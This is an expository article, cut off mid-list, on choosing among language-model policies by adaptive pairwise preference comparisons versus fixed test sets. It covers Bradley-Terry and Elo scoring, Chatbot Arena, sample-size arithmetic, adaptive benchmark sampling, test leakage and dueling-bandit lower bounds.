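# Comparing language-model policies by adaptively chosen pairwise preferences: cost, noise and sample efficiency

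## What is compared, and how votes become scores

A language-model policy is a language model together with the prompt, guardrails and sampling settings that determine its responses. Anyone deploying a model has to choose a policy, usually from several candidates. These may differ in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user message), the strictness of the content filter, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), or the model itself. One way to choose is to score every candidate on the same test. Another is to give two candidates the same request and ask a person or a second language model which response is better. The second method is adaptive when earlier judgments are used to choose the next pair of candidates.

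Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of paired comparisons in 1952, and chess organisations have rated players from wins and losses for more than 60 years. Researchers have used the same methods to rank chatbots since 2023.

### A single comparison

Suppose an online shop is choosing between two system prompts for its customer-service assistant. Prompt A asks for answers of at most three sentences, with a link to the relevant help page. Prompt B asks the assistant to acknowledge the problem, then go through the solution step by step. A customer writes that a parcel shows as delivered but never arrived. The shop runs the message through both policies and shows the two replies, unlabelled, to a judge, the person or model that decides which is better. The judge picks B's reply, and the shop records this one comparison as a 1 for B and a 0 for A.

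A single judgment that policy B's response is better than policy A's is weak evidence that B is the better policy. Another customer's message might have suited A. The same message, run again, would have produced different wording, because the model samples its output at random. A second judge might also have disagreed with the first. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, therefore compare policies by an average over all three sources of randomness. They set D(i, j) = 1 when the judge prefers policy i's response to policy j's and 0 otherwise, and define the win probability μ(i, j) as the expected value of D(i, j). If B's win probability against A is 0.55, then A's against B is 0.45. At 0.50, each policy is equally likely to win.

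A win probability applies only to a particular population of requests and judges. Prompt B might win among customers with complaints and lose among customers who only want a tracking number, so its overall win probability would depend on the mix of messages. A win probability also applies only to an exact configuration, because the same model with different settings is a different policy. For example, Arena (2026), a public leaderboard of language models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, at 1,503 points with the setting "High" and at 1,496 without it.

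Candidates multiply quickly. Three prompts, two guardrails and two temperatures make 12 policies, and 12 policies make 66 pairs.

Hu and colleagues use preferences rather than marks out of ten because, they argue, in many applications nobody can assign a reliable number to a response. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, add that a crowd of users will not share a grading rubric, so one person's seven may be another's nine. Choosing the better of two replies avoids the problem. But a preference carries only relative information. If both replies to the parcel complaint are useless, the vote still produces a winner, and the shop learns nothing about whether either prompt is good enough to use.

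### Two separate choices

An evaluation can use either scores or preferences, with a plan that is either fixed in advance or adaptive. All four combinations exist or are easy to build.

| | Plan fixed in advance | Plan depends on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute score** | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam: every policy answers the same questions and a program counts the correct answers | The shop marks each reply out of ten and, after every batch, sends more messages to the prompts still in contention |
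| **Pairwise preference** | AlpacaEval: a fixed list of instructions, on which a model judge compares each policy's response with a reference response | A tournament in which the votes so far determine the next pair of policies |

Discussions of language models tend to leave out the top right cell, although it has a large literature. Simulation researchers call this problem ranking and selection. An engineer has a handful of designs, each run of the simulator returns a noisy number, and the procedure allocates more runs to the designs that are hard to tell apart. Hu and colleagues relate their work to this literature and point out that its procedures do not carry over directly, since a preference gives no numerical reward to average.

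If an adaptive tournament picks a better policy than a fixed exam does, the gain could come from using preferences, from choosing pairs adaptively, or from both. Separating these effects requires comparisons that change one thing at a time. For instance, comparing an adaptive tournament with one that draws every pair with equal probability tests the effect of adaptive choice.

There is a further distinction, between a static list of prompts and a live stream of new ones, which Chiang and colleagues use to classify benchmarks. Live does not imply adaptive. In the first week of Chatbot Arena, by the account in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the organisers paired models according to a ranking they already expected, then switched to drawing pairs uniformly. Every prompt came fresh from a user, yet neither rule depended on the votes. (The platform later moved to adaptive rules.)

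Hu and colleagues list three parts of an adaptive design: a selection rule for picking the next pair based on the results so far, a stopping rule for ending the collection of votes, and a decision rule for identifying the best policy. A fixed design sets the pairs and the stopping point before voting begins.

### Arena

Most of the public data on pairwise comparison comes from one website, Chatbot Arena. Students and researchers at UC Berkeley started it in spring 2023 under their group's name, LMSYS. Its first leaderboard ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. The company that grew out of the project renamed itself Arena in January 2026.

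A visitor to Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for one, call a tie, declare both bad, or keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the rankings. By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard used 9,241,799 votes over 427 models. *$100M in eight months*, by Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total for the whole platform, which also ranks image, video and coding models, at more than 82 million votes in June 2026. The title refers to Arena's annualised revenue, which comes from a paid evaluation service. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service's customers include model laboratories,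 so some firms on the leaderboard also pay the firm that runs it.

Arena's ranking describes its visitors' preferences among responses to whatever they type. This may help the shop with two prompts choose a base model, but it cannot show whether customers with missing parcels want three sentences or a step-by-step guide.

### From win probabilities to one score

With 427 models there are 90,951 pairs. Nine million votes spread evenly over them would give about 100 votes a pair, too few to separate two models of similar quality. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the table of win probabilities with one number per policy. If A and B have scores a and b, then

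P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference a − b. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, and as the gap widens, the higher-scoring policy's probability of being preferred approaches 1 without reaching it. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences, so analysts set one policy's score to a convenient value.

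Under this formula, A's odds of beating B are e^(a − b), so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B in 60 comparisons out of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C at the same rate, the model puts A's odds against C at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a win probability of 0.69, even if A and C have never been compared. Votes on one pair therefore inform the estimate for another, which is the main reason a leaderboard can work with so few votes per pair. But the model assumes that odds multiply this way, and real preferences might not fit. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that cycle.

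Leaderboards usually print the scores on the scale that chess players know, named after Arpad Elo:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where A and B now stand for the two ratings. It is the same curve with a different unit, one Bradley–Terry unit being about 174 Elo points. A gap of 35 points is a win probability of about 0.55, a gap of 100 points about 0.64, and a gap of 400 points about 0.91.

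Gaps on a leaderboard look smaller when converted to win probabilities. On Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Its win probability was 0.51 against the second model, which had 1,520 points, and 0.55 against the fifteenth, which had 1,493. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a far smaller and cheaper model 222 points behind at 1,305, it was 0.78, so voters would still prefer the smaller model more than one time in five.

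Scoring requires a rule for counting ties. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, so a score of 0.55 can mean that one model wins slightly more often than the other, or that most votes are ties and one model wins most of the rest.

### Why leaderboards left running Elo

The formula leaves open how to get the scores from the votes. Chatbot Arena started with the chess procedure, which updates two ratings after each game:

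new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability from the current ratings, and K limits how much one game can change a player's rating. If K = 32 and A and B both start at 1,000, a win for A in the first vote moves A to 1,016 and B to 984. A's expected result is now 0.546, so when B wins the second vote, A loses 17.5 points and finishes at 998.5, three points behind B. If the votes came in the opposite order, A would finish three points ahead. Each player has one win in both cases, but the one who wins the second vote ranks higher.

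Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess because players improve and decline. It also lets anybody update a rating after a game without consulting the full record. LMSYS's *New models & Elo system update* (2023) argues that neither advantage applies to a leaderboard of language models, because most models do not change after release and the organisers hold every vote. The ratings also fluctuated considerably. The team tried to find a K that would keep them stable and still let new models climb, and ended up shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the results. That steadied the scores but produced confidence intervals that were too wide. The blogger bryanyzhu, in *Blog posts*, describes a demonstration with Arena's data in which replaying the votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

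With a fixed K, the latest votes keep moving the Elo rating, however many votes came before. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) states formally that the running score does not converge to the true score, whereas a joint fit does, provided a true score exists.

A joint fit uses all the votes at once to find the scores that make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With these scores, each policy's predicted number of wins, summed over the opponents it met, equals its actual number. The order of the votes does not matter, so A and B get equal scores in the two-vote example. LMSYS switched to a joint fit in December 2023 and found that average scores and ranks barely changed, while the intervals were now wide for new models with few votes and narrow for established ones, as they should be.

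The joint fit requires each policy to stay fixed, but hosted models sometimes change. OpenAI switched GPT-4 versions in June 2023, and LMSYS had been pooling the votes for both. When LMSYS separated the votes, the March version had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which implies a win probability of 0.57 for the March version. LMSYS could not tell how much of this gap reflected a real preference, because different users had judged the two versions against different opponents, so it put the March version back online to collect new votes.

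In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested several rating systems on language-model comparisons and confirmed that Elo ranks inconsistently. They fitted each system to part of two crowdsourced datasets and checked its rankings against win rates in the remainder. According to a summary by University of Michigan Engineering (2025), Glicko gave the most consistent results, while Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. This is a concern for adaptive selection, which deliberately makes those numbers unequal. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, unequal counts would make scores less precise for policies with fewer comparisons but introduce no lasting error. Where it holds only roughly, the fitted scores depend on which pairs supplied most of the votes. Chiang and colleagues address this by giving often-chosen pairs less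 weight per vote, and Arena still fits Bradley–Terry scores.

### How many votes a gap needs

Back to the shop. Suppose B's true win probability against A is 0.55. The shop wants at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference where there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (80% power). The textbook formula for the number of votes is

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780,

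where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates. For win probabilities near one half this shortens to roughly 2/d², with d the distance from 0.50. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the votes.

| Gap in Elo points | Win probability | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 27 |
| 70 | 0.60 | 200 |
| 35 | 0.55 | 780 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 19,300 |
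| 2 | 0.503 | 237,000 |

Cases like those in the bottom rows occur in practice. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of Arena's rankings, shows Claude Fable 5 in first place in early September with 1,507 ± 5 points on 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) second with 1,505 ± 4 on 72,099. The two models had fewer than 100,000 votes between them, spread over all their opponents, which is far too few to resolve a two-point lead. The margins are about what theory predicts. A policy compared only with equally strong opponents of known strength has a 95% margin of roughly 681/√n points after n votes, or about ±4 and ±2.5 for these counts. Real margins should be somewhat wider, because the opponents' scores are also estimates and a vote on a lopsided pair carries less information. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, which is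 the honest way to present such a list.

The shop's customers would never notice the improvement from a policy with a win probability of 0.503, but 0.55 may well be worth having. With 12 candidate policies, testing all 66 pairs separately at 780 votes each would take about 51,500 comparisons. This figure assumes that votes are independent and that their number is fixed beforehand. Fifty votes from one employee provide much less information than fifty from different customers, and a shop that checks the tally every evening and stops at the first significant result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

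Few organisations can pay people for 51,500 judgements, and views differ on what to do instead. One option is to keep fixed test sets, which are cheap to rerun, give every policy the same prompts and let outsiders repeat the measurement. Another is to choose comparisons adaptively, dropping policies with no real chance of winning early and using the remaining votes on pairs still in doubt. A third is to have models judge, so that the 51,500 comparisons incur computing costs instead of payments to people. These options can be combined. AlpacaEval uses a model judge with a fixed list of prompts, and an adaptive tournament can also use a model judge.

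## The case for fixed test sets

A fixed test set needs no voters. The shop could write 1,000 customer messages with answers that a program can check, such as how many days a customer has to return a pair of shoes. Twelve candidate policies produce 12,000 replies, and the program grades them overnight. Because every policy has answered every message, the shop can calculate all 66 pairwise differences from the same grades. If somebody writes a thirteenth prompt next month, the shop generates 1,000 more replies and compares their grades with the stored ones. In a live tournament, the new policy would need opponents, which would have to answer the new messages too.

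Anyone who has the messages and the grading program can repeat the measurement. The score may change slightly, because language models vary from run to run even at zero temperature with a fixed random seed (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026, *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*). But the messages and the grading stay the same, which isn't guaranteed when visitors write the messages and judge the answers.

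Answers to many standard benchmarks, including MMLU and the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, can be checked by rule for almost nothing. The main expense is producing the answers. Wu and colleagues cite $9,337 in fees for a single run of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks.

### Why shared prompts reduce noise

Some messages are easy for every policy, and some are too hard for any of them. If policies A and B answer different messages, A may score higher because it got easier ones. Giving both policies the same messages removes most of that luck from the comparison.

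Suppose A gets 80% of the shop's 1,000 messages right, B gets 78%, and they disagree on 10%.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 740 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 160 |

Only the 100 disagreements affect the gap. Each message scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. These scores have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0996/1,000) ≈ 0.010. If each policy is instead tested on a separate sample of 1,000 messages, the variances of the two policies' scores add to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.3316, and the standard error is 0.018. A two-point lead is therefore two standard errors with a shared test set but only about 1.1 with separate samples. To match the shared set's precision, separate samples would need about 3,330 messages per policy rather than 1,000.

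Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the variance of the difference between two models' mean scores, which is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), all divided by the number of questions. The covariance is positive, and so lowers the variance, whenever the two models tend to score low on the same questions. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires only a question-by-question analysis and no extra answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the calculation to more than two models. A pairwise vote gets some of the same benefit because both policies answer the same prompt, but a fixed set gives it to all twelve policies at once.

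Disagreement on 10% of items is a favourable case. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) computed paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference is about equal to the variance of one model's score. At 80% accuracy, that means disagreement on about 16% of items and a standard error of 0.013. Pairing thus typically halves the variance, rather than cutting it by 70% as it does at 10% disagreement. Two system prompts on the same base model probably agree more often than two unrelated models do, so the shop's standard error may well be lower than the rule predicts.

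The remaining noise comes mostly from the randomness of the replies, which Wang found is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several replies to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the analyst ignores the pairing and samples one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Lowering the temperature also makes replies less random, but it changes the policy under test, and Miller shows that it can increase the variance between questions.

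The arithmetic also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled. If the shop writes ten variants of each complaint, its 1,000 messages could give an estimate little more precise than 100 independent messages would.

### Reading a fixed set adaptively

Evaluators don't have to run the whole test set on every policy. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) started with empty tables that had a row for each policy and a column for each question. They filled in one batch of cells at a time, using earlier results to choose the next cells, to find the policy with the highest average score.

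Their simpler method comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how to divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown value. Each policy i gets an optimistic estimate

Bᵢ = (average score so far) + √(a/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of questions it has answered and a controls how much the rule explores. The policy with the highest Bᵢ answers the next question, drawn at random from those it has not seen. Take a = 1. A prompt with 20 correct answers out of 25 has an estimate of 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, and one with 5 out of 9 has 0.56 + 0.33 = 0.89. The first prompt goes next, and if it stays at 80%, the rule will not return to the second until the first has answered about 127 questions. A poor policy therefore drops out of contention after a handful of answers.

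The second method also predicts the empty cells. If each score were a policy's strength multiplied by a question's easiness, the table would have rank one, and m + n − 1 well-placed cells would determine all m × n cells. Real tables are close enough to rank one for the approximation to help. Zhou and colleagues fill 5% of the cells at random, fit 64 rank-one approximations to slightly different subsets of the data, and use the spread among the 64 predictions to measure uncertainty. They then have the policy with the best optimistic estimate answer the question on which the predictions disagree most.

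These methods found the best policy with 5–15% of the usual resources. In a table of 153 models on AlpacaEval, filling 8% of the cells was enough, compared with 80–90% when cells were filled at random. The size of the reduction depends on how many policies score close to the best one, which Zhou and colleagues measure by summing 1/gap² over all the other policies. One policy two percentage points behind the best adds 2,500 to the sum, while ten policies twenty points behind add 250 in total. As in the shop's case, different prompts for the same model tend to score alike, and the hardest of these tables required over 20% of the cells. Predicting the missing cells helped most in these hard cases, while on AlpacaEval the plain bandit did slightly better.

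More recent methods choose questions to suit the model under test, as computerised school exams do for pupils. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use item response theory, in which the chance that a model of ability θ answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

Here bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With aⱼ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question as an opponent whose score is bⱼ. The information a question gives about θ is aⱼ²P(1 − P), which peaks when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A question the model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much. The procedure selects the most informative question, re-estimates θ, and repeats.

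Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulties from the results of 102 earlier models, then tested the method on training checkpoints from six others. They measured how far each ranking was from the ranking on a second benchmark for the same skill, and how much the score jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

| | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, ability estimate | Chosen questions, ability estimate |
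|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, 10 questions | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 500 questions | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumpiness, 10 questions | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Jumpiness, 500 questions | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The middle column separates the effect of weighing questions by difficulty from that of choosing them adaptively. Most of the improvement in ranking comes from the weighing. Adaptive choice adds little to ranking once there are 500 questions, but it is the main reason the scores are steadier. On MMLU, the full method beat random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth as many questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same loop to safety tests.

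When policies answer different questions, they no longer share all the random variation that comes from the choice of questions, so comparing them depends on the fitted difficulties. A model better than all 102 predecessors also soon reaches the questions that none of them solved, which the method cannot distinguish by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues advise refitting regularly.

A more drastic shortcut is to predict a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a new model's remaining scores to within 4.83 points from five known scores, and to within 2.57 points from ten. That is accurate enough for a rough profile of a model, but too imprecise to detect a two-point gap between prompts.

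### When uniform querying wins

Wu and colleagues wanted the savings of adaptive choice together with an honest margin of error. Their method predicts the new model's answer to every question from the records of earlier models, then asks mainly the questions whose answers are uncertain or would improve the predictions. Each observed answer corrects the predicted average by

(actual result − predicted result) / (N × selection probability),

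where N is the number of questions. Dividing by the selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. At best, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with a fifth of the queries.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used this prediction model to build an interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it, so that querying can stop once the interval is narrow enough. They simulated five new models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One resembled the historical models, two were much weaker or stronger, one was weak on different questions, and one had a hand-made pattern of mostly easy questions. For each model, they counted the queries needed under uniform querying and three adaptive rules. No rule was best for all five models. Uniform querying sometimes beat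 the adaptive rules, and with one of the two ways of building the interval it was competitive for all five.

Hsu and Shekhar identify two causes. The first is that the predictions are wrong when the new model differs from its predecessors, so the rules query the wrong questions. The second is that the selection rule is uneven. If a rule gives some question only a twentieth of its chance under uniform querying, as the adaptive rules here could come close to doing, the correction for that question is multiplied by twenty. The interval has to allow for such a large correction from the start, so it shrinks slowly. Better predictions do not fix this second problem. In a separate test, Hsu and Shekhar gave the rules each question's true probability of a correct answer, and adaptive querying still did much worse than uniform querying with the same type of interval.

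This preliminary paper uses simulated answers and only 16 runs per setting, and its stricter intervals make it a different test from Wu and colleagues'. It also concerns the accuracy of a single model, and it gives no evidence against dropping weak policies early, which produced the bandit savings. The shop has no archive of earlier models' answers, so its sensible default is to send every remaining policy the same messages in the same random order. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, give rankings for this design that remain valid each time the results are checked.

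### Leaked questions

Public test sets end up on the web and then in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contains the strongest current evidence of this. It tests four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model receives a few solved examples and one test question, then continues the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out the test questions that followed it, in order, with their reference answers and, in one case, the original typo. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, in this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

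When every leaked item is marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average falls by 1.5 points. Marking leaked items wrong is harsh, since a model may have been able to solve some of them without the leak. But the count of leaked items includes only word-for-word matches, so it misses paraphrased leaks.

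Defenders of fixed sets can answer that a leak distorts a comparison only if it helps one model more than another. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the ranking of 47 public models on four benchmarks with their ranking on paraphrased versions of the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.997 and no model moved more than three places. The check can detect cheating, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell 17 places when ranked on the paraphrased questions instead of the originals. But the 47 models date from the time of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and a high correlation over a wide field is weak evidence about the order of the top two. Xiao and Cheng estimate that leakage has to favour some models by about 16 points before it reorders a leaderboard much.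 The gap between ERNIE's adjustment and DeepSeek's is about 15, so their conclusion no longer holds in general for current models, although the two papers measure inflation differently.

Leaked test questions are less of a problem for the shop. Its twelve system prompts run on one base model, so they all share the same leaks, and messages that the shop wrote last week and never published cannot have been in the model's training data. Public benchmarks can also keep their questions private, as the multilingual test *M-GATE* (2026) does while keeping its leaderboard public. But outsiders then cannot repeat the measurement, and repeatability is one of the main attractions of a fixed set.

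### Saturated and faulty sets

A test set is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling and the differences between them are within the noise. Several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent reports, including those for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, omit MMLU. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that top scores were closer together on heavily cited benchmarks and further apart on those with more questions. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant.

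When scores approach the maximum, errors in the test itself start to matter. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models kept failing and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, so a model without leaked knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. OpenAI dropped the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

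Choosing questions adaptively helps here. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful signal in an ageing set lies in the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked, and adaptive selection gives strong models mostly hard questions. Hofmann and colleagues found 0.75 mislabelled questions per hundred chosen at random from MMLU and 0.01 per hundred chosen by their method, because questions with wrong answer keys usually have low discrimination. But a question that no model has passed may be very hard or broken, and it is impossible to tell which from response data alone.

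Switching to preferences does not remove the need for upkeep, because reference models become outdated much as test questions do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts new models' abilities by having a model judge compare their answers with those of reference models. On science tasks, the prediction error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. The shop does not have this problem while its policies score around 80%, and it can add harder messages when they improve.

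### Open-ended tasks and real prompts

No program can decide whether a shop's reply to an upset customer strikes the right tone. This is the most serious limit on automatic grading, and it applies to much of what people use language models for. A program can check parts of the reply, such as whether it links to the right form or promises a refund the shop does not offer, but the shop needs a judge for the rest. It could still use a fixed list of messages and store the replies, as AlpacaEval does, but grading would no longer be cheap or exactly repeatable. If the graders are experts such as doctors or lawyers, grading can become the largest cost.

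The last objection is that test questions do not resemble what users type. Miller's standard errors treat the questions as a random sample from a larger population. If that population differs from what users type, adding more questions reduces the standard error but does not correct the mismatch. Wu and colleagues avoid the random-sampling assumption by estimating accuracy only on the questions in the set. This makes the interval valid but leaves open whether the result applies to other questions.

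The shop can meet this objection by drawing its 1,000 messages at random from last month's inbox, but they will go out of date. A new courier or a change to the returns rules alters both the messages customers send and the correct answers. Once the shop replaces part of the set, it has no grades for its older policies on the new items, so it has to rerun those policies or compare only on the items that remain. A single message also cannot test how a policy handles the customer's second message, because the second message depends on the policy's first reply.

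## The case for choosing comparisons adaptively

Adaptive designs for language models usually collect preferences between two replies instead of scores for single replies. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, argue that people often find it easier to say which of two options is better than to score them consistently. Even one reviewer's scores can drift. The same reply might get a 7 in the morning and a 6 after an afternoon of complaints. If the reviewer sees both replies that afternoon, the bad mood lowers both scores and the preference stays the same. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, make a similar case for model judges, whose numerical scores are often poorly calibrated and inconsistent with one another.

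Both papers give this as a reason for their approach but do not test it. Votes record which reply is better but not by how much. If quality differences followed a normal distribution and reviewers could report them exactly, close contests would need about 1.6 times as many votes as pairs of marks. Votes are the better choice only if marks are unreliable enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

### One defeat is enough

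With K policies there are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the shop would need votes on all 66 pairs of its 12 prompts to fill in the table of win probabilities. It needs far fewer to choose one prompt. If the best prompt beats all the others, one convincing defeat is enough to rule a prompt out. Eleven defeats, one for each of the other prompts, leave only the best, and the remaining 55 pairs can stay unresolved. The shop doesn't know in advance which eleven pairs it needs, so it has to use the early votes to choose which pairs to compare next.

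Hu and colleagues define the best policy as

i* = the policy i with the largest value of min μ(i, j),

where the minimum runs over all opponents j. In other words, they look at each policy's worst matchup and pick the policy whose worst matchup is best. A prompt that beats ten rivals 80% of the time but wins only 45% against the eleventh ranks below one that beats everybody 52% of the time. A policy whose worst win probability is above one half beats every other policy, and voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner.

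The theory that follows assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Gharat and colleagues examined several tables of preferences among language models and found that this was the only usual structural assumption that held in all of them. In Chatbot Arena's votes on vision tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model in the table. Below it, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. This cycle makes a full ranking impossible, but it does not affect the search for the best model, since all three lose to Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp.

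### A floor on the number of comparisons

Suppose a procedure must identify the best policy with error probability at most δ, whatever the true win probabilities are. Hu and colleagues derive the minimum number of comparisons that any such procedure needs on average.

Their proof compares the real situation, in which prompt B is the best, with an imagined one in which prompt A is. At δ = 0.05 the procedure must name B at least 95% of the time in the first situation and at most 5% of the time in the second. It sees only votes, so the votes have to distinguish the two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a single vote does this:

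d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the pair's real win probability and q the imagined one.

The hardest situation to rule out is the one that differs least from reality. To make A the best, every matchup that A really loses has to become a narrow win, so those win probabilities move just past one half and all the others stay as they are. A vote between A and an opponent that beats it with probability p therefore provides d(p, ½) of evidence against A. For each inferior policy i, the expected numbers of comparisons N(i, j) must satisfy

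Σ N(i, j) × d(μ(i, j), ½) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where the sum runs over the policies j that beat i. The right-hand side is the same divergence applied to the two error rates. It equals 2.65 at δ = 0.05 and 4.50 at δ = 0.01.

Each pair has only one loser, so a vote counts towards only one of these requirements. The cheapest way to meet the requirement for policy i is to compare it only with the opponent that beats it most clearly. If dᵢ is the information in one such comparison, then

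expected comparisons ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) × Σ 1/dᵢ,

and the best share of the votes for policy i is 1/dᵢ divided by the sum of these terms over all inferior policies. Near one half, d(p, ½) is roughly 2(p − ½)², so the number of comparisons depends on the gap in the same way as in the textbook formula.

### Four prompts

Suppose the shop has four prompts, and each row's prompt beats each column's with the probability shown.

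| | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **A** | | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **C** | | | 0.67 |

B is the best prompt, and each of the other prompts loses more clearly to B than to any other opponent. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives these figures.

| Prompt to rule out | B's win probability | Information per comparison, d | 1/d | Share | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.0050 | 199.7 | 78% | 529 |
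| C | 0.60 | 0.0201 | 49.7 | 19% | 132 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.1308 | 7.6 | 3% | 20 |

The total is about 680 comparisons. A plan that samples all six pairs equally has to continue until it has compared A and B 529 times, because only B beats A. By then it has also compared each of the other five pairs 529 times, for a total of about 3,200. Dropping the three pairs without B would halve that to about 1,590. The rest of the saving comes from using fewer comparisons on the opponents that B beats easily.

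The 529 votes are fewer than the 780 from the textbook formula for the same win probability. That formula fixes the number of votes in advance, while the floor applies to the average length of a procedure that can stop early when the evidence happens to be strong. Reducing δ from 5% to 1% raises the floor from 680 to about 1,160.

A policy can sometimes be ruled out in fewer comparisons against another inferior policy than against the best one. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, give an example in which policy 1 beats each of three others with probability 0.6, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. At δ = 0.05, ruling out all three takes at least 395 comparisons against policy 1, but only 22 against each other.

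In that second plan, policy 1 wins without appearing in a single comparison. The votes show only that each of the other three loses to another policy, so the conclusion that policy 1 is best depends on the assumption that some policy beats all the rest. If that assumption is false, the plan still selects policy 1. A team using this design should collect some votes comparing the winner directly with other policies before deploying it.

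### The procedure

The ideal shares depend on the win probabilities, which the shop doesn't know. Hu and colleagues' procedure, LLM-PO, estimates them as it goes. Its version for policies with no assumed structure has five steps.

1. Choose δ and compare every pair a small, fixed number of times.
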